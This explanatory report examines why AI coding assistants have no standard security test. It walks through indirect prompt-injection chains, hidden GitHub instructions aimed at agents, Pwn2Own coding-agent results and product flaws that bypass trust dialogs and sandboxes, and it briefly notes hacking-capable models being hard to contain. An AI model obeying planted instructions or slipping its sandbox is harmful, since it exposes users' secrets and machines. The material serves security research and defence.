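# Why AI coding assistants have no safe, standard security test, and how testing them differs from penetration testing

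## Coding assistants, and how they are attacked

A coding assistant is a product that lets a language model read a software project, edit its files and run commands on a computer. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers use them to fix bugs, write tests and review other people's changes, often without supervising them closely. Much of what an assistant reads, such as downloaded libraries, web pages and bug reports, comes from strangers. Someone who controls one of those texts may be able to steer the assistant and, through it, the computer it runs on.

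Companies commission penetration tests to find out whether ordinary software can withstand an attacker. In a penetration test, authorised testers attack a defined system and then report to its owner. Coding assistants have no equivalent test that is both generally accepted by researchers and safe to run, partly because of how the assistants are built.

### The parts of an assistant

The language model in a coding assistant only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, gives it tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from next. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an assistant asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, find and edit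 the relevant files, and run the tests again.

All of this accumulates in the context window, which holds the user's requests, the developer's standing instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands.

The harness also enforces permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, describes two layers. A sandbox limits what a command can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. An approval prompt protects the user only if the person answering it decides correctly, whereas a sandbox does not depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's boundary around the project folder is a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

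The user's credentials are a large part of what makes an assistant worth attacking. An assistant on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can run any command that the developer could. It may therefore be able to reach access tokens for the company's code, keys to its servers and passwords in configuration files.

### One attack, step by step

Prompt injection is the general name for slipping malicious instructions into the text a model works from. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) survey 78 studies in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. They call an injection direct when the attacker enters the instructions through the assistant's main input, and indirect when the attacker hides them in outside material that the assistant will read. In the indirect case, the attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding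 prompt injections* uses the term only for this kind of third-party interference.

Suppose a developer downloads someone else's project, and one of its files contains a paragraph addressed to AI assistants. The attack can work only if the developer opens the project and lets the assistant work there. Claude Code shows a trust dialog the first time it starts in a new folder, and Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted. Either safeguard could stop the attack, but the developer downloaded the project to work on it and will presumably trust the folder.

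Next the assistant reads the file, and the planted paragraph enters the context window. The harness can screen incoming text. Anthropic, for example, checks web pages, files and tool outputs, and adds a warning for the model when something looks like an injection. The model may also have learned in training to ignore such text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on filters, because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a plausible request comes with a plausible reason. Detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to do so.

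If the model follows the planted instruction, it will output a request to run a command, such as one that collects the passwords in the project. The approval step could stop the attack here if it is switched on. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with automatic execution enabled, and planted commands ran in up to 84% of attempts.

Even when a human is asked for permission, this offers little protection. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Anthropic also had a research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and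 about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own projects. Still, these factors would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap between the testers and the classifier.

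Finally, the data has to leave the machine. A sandbox without network access stops this even if every earlier defense has failed. Codex keeps the network off by default, and its cloud version removes configured secrets before the model starts work. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on. Anthropic says this sandbox can isolate even a successful injection. Developers also have reasons to allow network access, such as fetching software packages, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the risks.

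How often the whole chain succeeds depends on both the model and the harness. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in Claude Code with the classifier on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. With the permission system bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models and the test could show little about the classifier. The scenarios also used browser tools, and results might differ for a planted file in a code project.

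### Why the model cannot simply ignore planted text

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. The fix is to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, argues that no such fix may exist for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data.

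Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by wrapping text in tags that identify it as the user's, the model's own or a tool's output, and training the model to give the user's text more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag didn't match. In one model, when text was written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output, the classifiers gave a probability of about 88% that it was user text and only 9% that it was tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out data, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases where this confusion was lowest and in 70% where it was highest.

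That is evidence about particular models, and better training might improve on it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to show that no training could make the separation perfect. They imagine an ideal guesser who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the guesser's lowest possible error rate is

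½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so the error disappears only when there is no overlap. For single tokens there must be some, since a word like "write" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Untrusted text then feeds into the same computation that produces the model's decision to use a tool, and no finite amount of training can cover every way of rephrasing or encoding an attack.

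The weak point is the step from single tokens to the deeper layers of the model, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those layers instead of proving it. If the assumption holds, the argument rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often attacks will work, and an error rate above zero can still be very small.

Identifying the source of every sentence would not fully solve the problem, because assistants are supposed to follow some of what they read. Many projects include a file of instructions for coding assistants, such as how to run the tests, and a developer who downloads the project wants the assistant to follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile data can do damage even if the assistant doesn't treat it as an instruction, for example by supplying a wrong value that the assistant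 passes to a tool.

For these reasons, much recent work focuses on protections outside the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the problem to the way operating systems mark areas of memory as data that the processor must not execute. It concludes that assistants need labels on untrusted data and policy checks that the language model does not control. The impossibility argument of Pant and colleagues does not cover such external checks. A test of the model alone therefore cannot settle whether the product is safe, because one harness may let the model leak a password while another prevents it.

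### Three questions about security

People who ask whether a coding assistant is secure may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether an outsider can turn the assistant against its own user, as in the attack above. The second is whether a user can turn it against other people by having it find flaws in their software and break in. The third is whether either kind of attack stays inside the test environment when a researcher lets a model attempt it.

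The answers can differ for the same model. A model that refuses to help someone break into a system may still obey instructions planted by an attacker, and a model with no hacking skill can leak a password, since that takes one ordinary command. The main subject here is attacks on the assistant and its user, but misuse against others matters because it affects how testing can be done. Developers restrict access to their most capable models, and add refusals and monitoring, largely because they fear what those models could do to third parties, and honest testers face the same restrictions. Skill at breaking into systems also makes a model hard to contain, as several laboratories discovered in 2026.

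### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Laboratory attacks don't show whether anyone tries this in practice. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for attempts on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, where many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. They examined 142.7 million bug reports ("issues"), proposed changes ("pull requests") and comments. About 95 million of these were the complete set of public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026, and the rest came from a partial archive going back to August 2025. They also scanned the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most popular projects.

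Their detector looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent receives in full. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments, which are annotations that web pages don't show. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. One language model screened these and a stronger one rechecked what the first had flagged, leaving 13,141. Of those, 60% consisted entirely of text that GitHub had copied from the project's own forms. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text directed at AI, or 16 per million items searched.

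| Use of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping outside agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks on somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Attacks made up one item in 3.3 million. The other 98% of the steering texts were mostly housekeeping, such as a note from one agent to others that it had already claimed a task. Six percent of all steering texts promoted a project. Among the two million README files, 107 projects had hidden text for AI and four had attacks.

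Without the hand review, an automatic count would have reported more than a thousand attacks instead of 43. The reviewers confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks, and found the other 11 attacks under a different label.

More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the targeted project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's setup. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models, using imitation tools that executed nothing. Four models never complied, and the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied fully or partly with eight. They tested each model once per attack, in an approximate copy of the real setup, so the result shows that some of these attacks can work but not how often they do.

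The count is a lower bound because it leaves out attacks that were not hidden. It also leaves out program code and the instruction files that assistants load when they start, which are among the likelier places to hide an attack in a downloaded project. Some of the 43 authors may not have meant harm. Six of the attacks directed data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an injection worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets and a victim cannot tell whether a researcher or a thief is responsible.

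## What makes a penetration test of ordinary software routine

Penetration testers copy the methods of real attackers to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. This definition comes from *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies. Testers often carry out real attacks on real systems and data. They also look for combinations of weaknesses, since several flaws together may give an attacker more access than any one of them would.

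A small online shop might have a web page where customers type an order number, and software that pastes whatever they type into a database query, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '1042'`. In a simple SQL injection attack, someone types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, which turns the end of the query into `WHERE number = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders.

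### From permission to retest

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the shop's managers and the testers draw up rules of engagement, a document that authorises actions the shop's policies would normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. It lists the testers, their working hours, their tools, the addresses they may attack and those they must leave alone. The shop might exclude its payroll database. The document also covers what to do if something breaks or the testers find a real intruder, and how they must store and later destroy any data they collect. The leader of the test team and the shop's senior management both sign it.

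In the discovery phase, the testers find out which machines and services they can reach and check them against databases of known weaknesses. Automated scanners do this much faster than people working by hand, but people can find new or obscure flaws that the scanners miss. In the shop, a tester might notice that a stray quotation mark in the order number produces a database error.

The tester then submits the crafted order number, and other people's orders appear. If the same trick exposes an administrator's password, the tester can log in and look for further weaknesses, so the test returns to discovery. The two sides can agree that testers will stop before a step that would cause damage, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that even experienced testers cannot eliminate the risk of disabling a system. Because of this risk and the cost, they think one penetration test a year may be enough,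 with cheaper scans in between.

The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Here the repair is the usual fix for SQL injection, which keeps the query separate from the input. The shop's developers try it on a copy of the site, in case it breaks something, and then change the live site. When the testers type the same characters into the same box again, the database searches for them as an order number and finds no match.

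### Six features that make it routine

The shop owns its website, so its managers can permit an attack on it. Typing the same characters into another shop's website without permission could be a crime. If part of the shop's system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend involving lawyers in every intrusive test. Even so, only a few people normally need to sign to authorize the test.

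The shop's software also has to stay the same while the testers work on it. Scarfone and colleagues advise against testing during upgrades, and they warn that administrators may want to fix each weakness as soon as they hear of it. Testers can also work on a duplicate of the live system. The shop will change its website later, and the guide describes any assessment as a snapshot of security at one point in time. But the assessment still covers a particular version with particular settings, which someone else could install and examine.

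Testers can reproduce a finding on such a target. The crafted order number works no matter who types it or how often, and a developer can point to the line of code responsible. Testers can therefore try an attack by hand, see whether any orders come back, and weed out the many false alarms that automated scanners produce. They also log the time, tool and command for each step so that others can follow it. Hacking contests such as Pwn2Own rely on reproducibility too, since entrants have to show an attack working.

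*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) lists deterministic failure as one difference between traditional software and AI. This slightly oversimplifies, because some ordinary flaws are race conditions, which an attacker can exploit only by acting in the brief interval while a program has special privileges. Such an attack may fail many times before it works, but testers can still trace it to a cause in the code and say what has to happen for it to succeed.

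When a flaw affects more than one organisation, people need a shared name for it. Suppose the faulty order page is part of a package that thousands of shops have installed. After disclosure, the flaw can receive an entry in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, and according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, professionals use these records to confirm they are discussing the same issue. If a scanner's warning and a supplier's patch carry the same CVE number, the shop knows that the patch addresses the flaw the scanner reported. A flaw gets no number if it is in code that only one shop uses and nobody discloses it.

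The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds a severity score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires an account, and how far it compromises the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A published formula then converts the answers into the score. Under version 3.1, the order-page flaw scores 7.5 if any stranger can read the whole database but change nothing, which is "high" in the bands given in NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. It scores 9.8, or "critical", if the stranger can also alter the data and take it offline.

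It is easy to read too much into these scores. NIST states that CVSS does not measure risk, and NIST's own scores cover only a flaw's innate characteristics. A flaw scored 9.8 therefore has the same score on the website of a shop with a million customers as on the website of a shop that has closed. When a supplier has announced a flaw without giving any details, NIST's policy has been to assume the worst and assign a 10.

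The system still gives flaws shared names, but it is under strain. US government funding for the CVE catalogue nearly lapsed in 2025, as O'Flaherty (2026) recounts in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, and more than 67,000 new records had appeared in 2026 by the middle of September, with AI-assisted research adding to the number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has proposed reforms to make the records more accurate. According to NIST (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to the records likely to matter most. They also no longer routinely calculate a second score when the organisation submitting a flaw has supplied one, so fewer scores get an independent check.

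Testers can retest a repair because they have a record of the attack and the system is otherwise the same. Scarfone and colleagues say that the test team can verify a repair only by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test, but that isn't always enough. If the shop's developers had merely blocked the word "OR", the original input would fail, but a slightly different one might still get through. Separating the query from the input removes the cause, so the variants fail too. A good retest therefore repeats the old attack and also checks that the repair addresses the reason the attack worked.

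Finally, testers have systems that are vulnerable on purpose. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, maintains a web application full of deliberate flaws. According to OWASP's *WebGoat*, few people have an online bank of their own to practise on, and professionals need a platform with known weaknesses to check that their tools work as advertised. Darknet describes one of the application's lessons, in which the learner uses SQL injection to steal fake credit card numbers. Juice Shop, a mock online shop, contains flaws from every category in OWASP's list of the ten main web security risks, according to OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*. Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) is another well-known example.

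The flaws are known in advance, so anyone can count how many a scanner finds. Testing also puts no customers at risk, as long as the practice system stays isolated. By default, WebGoat accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and OWASP tells users to disconnect from the internet while using it.

### Scans, red-team exercises and benchmarks

A vulnerability scan looks for signs of possible weaknesses. A scanner might report that the shop's order page appears open to SQL injection, while a penetration tester would exploit the flaw to retrieve the orders. Scans are cheap enough to run often, but they cannot show how far an attacker would get by combining the weaknesses they report.

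Harguess and Ward describe a red-team exercise as a simulation of a real attacker from beginning to end, with a broader scope than a penetration test. A red team might ignore the order page and phone an employee while posing as technical support. BreachLock, a security company, cites a similar definition, from another NIST publication, that covers attacks on an organisation's business processes as well as its computers. The two kinds of test overlap in practice. Scarfone and colleagues allow penetration testers to deceive employees and measure how well the defenders respond.

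A benchmark compares systems by giving them the same tasks and scoring them by the same rule. Penetration testers instead adapt each step to what they have just found, and they produce a list of weaknesses in one system. A shop with three findings is not necessarily safer than a shop with nine, because its testers may have had less time or a narrower scope. Practice systems come closer to being benchmarks, since several scanners can attack the same copy of Juice Shop, but that compares the scanners rather than the safety of real shops.

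### How "red teaming" changed when it reached AI

The term "red teaming" became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security professionals borrowed it for simulated break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. After a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how the term's meaning had changed. Thousands of people had signed up at the event to test eight language models. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number.

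The participants worked mainly by writing prompts, whereas a traditional red team would break into a system. They also spent much of their effort looking for bad behaviour by the model, such as false or offensive statements, which can occur without an attacker. CSET reports that some experts considered this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the older sense. Several companies kept more of the original meaning. Google's red-teaming programme, for example, included attempts to steal a model and to plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

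A customer therefore learns little from the word "red-teaming" alone. As CSET points out, a developer can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model without having established that the model is both safe and secure. The word's two meanings overlap for coding assistants, because an attacker can obtain someone's password by writing ordinary sentences.

### Penetration tests are not measurements either

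Penetration testing is inexact. It takes great expertise, and two teams could attack the same shop and return with different findings. The result also depends on where the testers begin. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish tests that simulate an outsider, who may know only the shop's internet addresses, from tests in which the testers start with an employee's access. Unlike criminals, testers have deadlines and systems they may not attack. Some administrators also tighten their security settings before a test and loosen them again afterwards.

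A report without findings is therefore weak evidence of security. The shop may have no serious flaws, the testers may have missed some, or the flaws may lie outside the agreed scope. Customers often want such a report anyway. The payment card industry's security standard requires penetration tests regularly and after system changes, according to LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*, so a shop may commission one largely because it has to.

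This objection is correct, but it applies mostly to clean reports. If the testers have extracted the orders, their skill and deadline no longer matter, because anyone with permission can repeat the attack. The profession has standardised its procedure and much of its vocabulary and made individual findings easy to check, but it has never produced a number that measures how secure a system is.

It would be unfair, then, to expect a test of coding assistants to guarantee security when penetration tests do not. Nor does penetration testing offer a model for ranking products, so anyone who publishes a ranking of assistants has to justify it on other grounds. What the comparison can fairly ask is whether testers of assistants have the same working conditions:

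1. Does the target have an owner who can authorise an attack on it?
2. Does the target stay the same for the length of the test?
3. Can other people reproduce a finding?
4. Do findings have shared names and severity scores?
5. Can testers check a repair by repeating the attack?
6. Do deliberately vulnerable systems exist for practice and for checking tools?

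## What counts as a vulnerability in a coding assistant

When a tester gets a coding assistant to leak a password, the cause may be a bug in the harness, such as a failure under certain conditions to ask for approval before running a command. Anyone with the same version can reproduce that bug, and a developer can fix the code. But the harness may also have worked as designed while the model followed an instruction planted in a file. In that case, there is no faulty line of code to fix, and the same file may cause a leak in one run but not in the next.

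A tendency of this kind is measured as a rate. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files, instruction files that teach an assistant how to do a particular task. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. Both rates are alarming, but a developer can't work out from either one what to change.

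Many attacks need both kinds of weakness. Planted text gets the model to request a command, and a mistake in the harness lets the command through. Someone then has to decide whether the result counts as a vulnerability. A hacking contest in May 2026 had to set written rules for this before anyone could win a prize.

### What Pwn2Own Berlin accepted

At Pwn2Own, researchers attack current products using flaws still unknown to the vendors. The organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, pays for reports of flaws and passes them on. Vendors then have 90 days to release a patch before the organiser publishes the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Coding agents were a new category in Berlin, and Childs (2026) urged entrants in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* to read the category's rules carefully.

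The Zero Day Initiative's rules required an attack to begin with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code project, and to arise from a common use of the assistant. The attack then had to run code of the contestant's choosing and act outside the product's intended sandbox and permissions. The assistants ran in their default configuration, with every unsafe mode switched off. A successful attack earned $40,000 against Claude Code or Codex and $30,000 against Cursor.

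The rules defined a vulnerability in large part by what they excluded. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, did not count unless they crossed a security boundary. Getting Codex to write a computer virus, for example, would have earned nothing. The rules also excluded attacks that only used a product's intended functions, attacks that needed a permissionless mode, and flaws in add-ons that did not come with the product.

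Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and his posts on the following two days give these results:

| Product | Attempts | Worked, with a new flaw | Worked, with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A fourth attack on an Anthropic product, the Claude Desktop app, also succeeded using a known flaw. The organiser calls such results "collisions" and usually pays less for them.

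All three attacks on Claude Code worked on stage, but the table lists none as a clean win because none of the flaws was new. Childs reports that Anthropic already knew about the flaw used in the first attack, and that on the last day one team used the same flaw as an earlier contestant and another used one that somebody had already disclosed. The lack of clean wins therefore doesn't show that Claude Code did best, since known flaws left its users that week no safer than new ones would have.

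The single failed attempt is also weak evidence. Le Duc Anh Vu of Viettel Cyber Security could not get his Codex attack working in the time allowed, but Childs reports that he broke into Cursor the next day. The number of attempts on each product depended on who entered and who withdrew. Like a penetration test, the contest proves that certain attacks worked against certain versions, but it cannot rank the products.

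The only technical detail published about Compass Security's winning attack on Codex is its classification as CWE-150 in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. This category covers programs that fail to neutralise characters with a special meaning for whatever reads them next, a mistake much like SQL injection. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a researcher who took part in the disclosures says the flaws in all three products were similar. The researcher attributes them to developer tools that can do more than is safe when an assistant uses them, and to assistants asking users to accept risks they may be unable to judge.

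### Tighter rules in October

The coding-agent category returned with updated rules when the contest moved to Ireland in October 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Cursor was no longer on the list. The Zero Day Initiative now excluded any prompt that "coerce[s] a model into performing malicious actions" and wanted the prompts in an entry to be model-agnostic, meaning they should not depend on which language model the assistant uses.

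To locate a fault, testers can swap the model for another. If the attack still works, the harness is probably to blame, although different models may share a weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an exploit aimed at Claude Code with three different Anthropic models and at Codex with GPT-5.5. This range of targets does not by itself show whether the exploit relies on a mistake in the harness or on a behavior that all four models share.

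The October rules make judging fairer, but they also make the contest less representative of the danger. The attack in which a hidden paragraph gets the model to collect passwords is now out of scope unless it also exposes a separate flaw in the product. Contestants still found such flaws. They hacked Codex on the first day, according to Antipov (2026), in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*, and the event paid out over $1.2 million for targets that included coding tools, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*.

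### Three product flaws

The security company Check Point found two flaws in Claude Code that show a vulnerability in a coding assistant may have little to do with the model. Both concern the time after a user opens an unfamiliar project but before they say whether they trust it.

CVE-2025-59536 was a mistake in how Claude Code handled user consent. Settings stored in a project could start other programs before the user had agreed to anything, so whoever wrote the project could run commands on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111, which starts those programs only after the user consents.

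In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could change the address where Claude Code sends its requests. Claude Code contacted that address before asking whether the user trusted the project, and the request included the user's API key, the secret that gives access to a paid Anthropic account. Version 2.0.65 fixed this by holding back such requests until the user confirms that they trust the project.

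Leaking the key would not have won a prize in Berlin, because the attacker ran no code. That seems a good reason to treat the contest's code-execution requirement as a rule for awarding prizes and not as part of the definition of a vulnerability. Both cases count as vulnerabilities because an outsider got past a limit that the product promised to enforce.

The third flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins, which are add-ons from online marketplaces that give the assistant new instructions and tools. A plugin that is harmless when someone reviews it may change later. The usual safeguard is pinning, in which the marketplace records an identifier for the exact version someone reviewed, and the assistant should install only that version.

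*Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, the company that found the flaw, explains that the assistants requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's code could therefore substitute a malicious version while the pin still appeared to hold. Once a user had installed a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace, the substituted code ran without any click and with the user's access to files and company systems.

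AIR argues that a marketplace can block some forms of the attack, but that only a change in the assistant restores the guarantee, because the assistant resolves the pin. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins and notes that its own customers were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. However, the fixes support its account of the cause. Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 both contain fixes, according to 三村 (2026), in *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」*. The attack works only if the attacker owns or takes over the place where the plugin's code is kept, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*.

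These cases suggest a working definition. A vulnerability in a coding assistant is a way for someone without authority over the user's machine or data to get past a limit that the product should enforce. Most disputes are about which limits the product should enforce. A vendor sets these out in a threat model, which states the attackers and kinds of failure the product is built to withstand, and researchers often disagree with the vendor's choices.

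### The user clicked "approve"

Suppose a coding assistant asks permission to run a command, the user agrees, and the command steals a password. The Zero Day Initiative's Berlin rules allowed attacks that need several interactions with the user. They generally excluded misleading displays but made an exception for permission prompts, so an attack could qualify if it made the prompt show one command while the assistant ran another. If the prompt was accurate but the user did not understand it, the product would have been working as intended.

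Anthropic took a similar position in February 2026, when the security company LayerX reported that an entry in someone's calendar could lead Claude Desktop to run commands through an extension. Anthropic declined to fix it and said the attack fell outside its threat model, because users choose to install these extensions and give them permission to run. LayerX replied that people who connect a calendar do not expect a stranger's invitation to reach a tool that can run commands, and that the app linked the calendar to that tool without telling them.

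The vendor's argument is reasonable when the user sees the actual command and knows enough to judge it, because a product that runs commands for developers has to run the ones they approve. The argument is much weaker when the user gave permission weeks earlier for some other purpose. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt, so a vendor that counts every approval as informed consent will classify most successful attacks as the victim's decision. The researcher at Trend Micro lists this misplaced trust in the user's judgement among the root causes of the flaws shown in Berlin, which puts at least part of the responsibility back on the product.

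### The user had trusted the project

Vendors tend to count something as a vulnerability if it happens before the user answers the trust dialog, as in the two Claude Code flaws above. After the user agrees, the project's own settings and scripts may legitimately do a great deal, as they could if the developer had downloaded the project and built it by hand.

The Zero Day Initiative's October contest rules follow this border closely. In an untrusted project, an attack must take effect before or while the trust question is on the screen, and the contestant may not answer it. Attacks inside a trusted folder are also eligible, but only if they use ordinary, harmless requests to the assistant and happen within one unbroken session. Git hooks, small programs that the version-control tool git runs automatically at certain moments, count as intended functionality under the rules. A contestant may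 use one to demonstrate an attack but also needs a separate flaw in the assistant. At the earlier Berlin contest, by contrast, flaws in the tools that an assistant relies on were in scope.

Trusting a project does not cancel every protection. If an assistant's sandbox is supposed to block writes outside the project, it must still block them after the user clicks "trust", and a way around the sandbox is still a flaw.

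Some vendors define vulnerabilities more narrowly. Oasis Security reported in September 2025 that Cursor shipped with its workspace-trust feature switched off, so a malicious project could run commands as soon as someone opened it. Cursor kept the default, explaining that the feature disables AI functions its users want. It advised people to switch the feature on, or use a simple text editor, for projects they suspected. Oasis considered the default itself the vulnerability. Cursor's reason is valid, but its advice helps only people who already suspect the project, and the attack targets those who don't.

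In a related complaint, Check Point reported that Claude Code ran commands stored in a project's settings without further confirmation after the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. This keeps the trust boundary in the same place but is meant to make the user's consent better informed, which may be the best one can do while projects have legitimate reasons to include such commands.

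The victim of the plugin flaw chose to install the plugin, but trusted one reviewed version and received a different one. This differs from misplaced trust. Trusting a project or plugin means trusting specific contents, so an attack that replaces them bypasses the user's decision.

### Another program did the damage

An assistant's output often becomes another program's input. Elad Meged of Novee Security looked for flaws at these points and presented his results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attacked the assistants of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in code projects where the companies themselves used them. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, notes that Meged kept the default settings, so no vendor could blame a careless configuration.

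OpenAI's automated workflow ran Codex in two passes that shared a folder. An attacker could get instructions written into a file during the first pass, and the second pass, which had more privileges, then loaded that file as trusted. OpenAI accepted the finding and split the workflow into isolated jobs, even though arguably neither pass did anything forbidden, since the first was allowed to write files and the second was allowed to read its instructions.

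In Claude Code, the other program was git. Anthropic's automated version for GitHub ran 23 checks on every command, and one of them treated a certain option as harmless text, but git interpreted it as the name of a program to run. Google had removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Gemini CLI started, but a command could still read the secrets from the process that had launched it. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the assistant handles trust.

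Meged's general diagnosis is that one part of a product labels something safe, and a later part relies on that label for a purpose the earlier check did not cover. All three vendors fixed their products, so they evidently accept responsibility for programs they connected themselves. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer makes the connection. If a customer writes a script that runs whatever the assistant posts in a comment, the mistake seems to be mainly the customer's, because Anthropic or OpenAI could not have known that anyone would treat a comment as a command.

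### The attack works one time in fifty

A low success rate does not by itself disqualify a finding, because ordinary flaws such as race conditions may also work only occasionally. Whether a finding counts depends on where the variation comes from and what happens on the successful run. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction once in fifty runs, and on that run a mistake in the harness lets the command out of the sandbox. The harness flaw is present in every run, so a tester can demonstrate it by sending the same tool request directly to the harness, without waiting for the model to follow the planted instruction.

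If no security boundary fails and the model misuses a permission it already has, the only thing to report is how often the attack works. Contests handle such attacks badly because they allow few attempts. Pwn2Own contestants get three attempts of ten minutes each, and if each attempt allows one try, an attack that works one time in fifty has about a 6% chance of winning. The same attack could still be useful to a criminal who plants the text in hundreds of projects.

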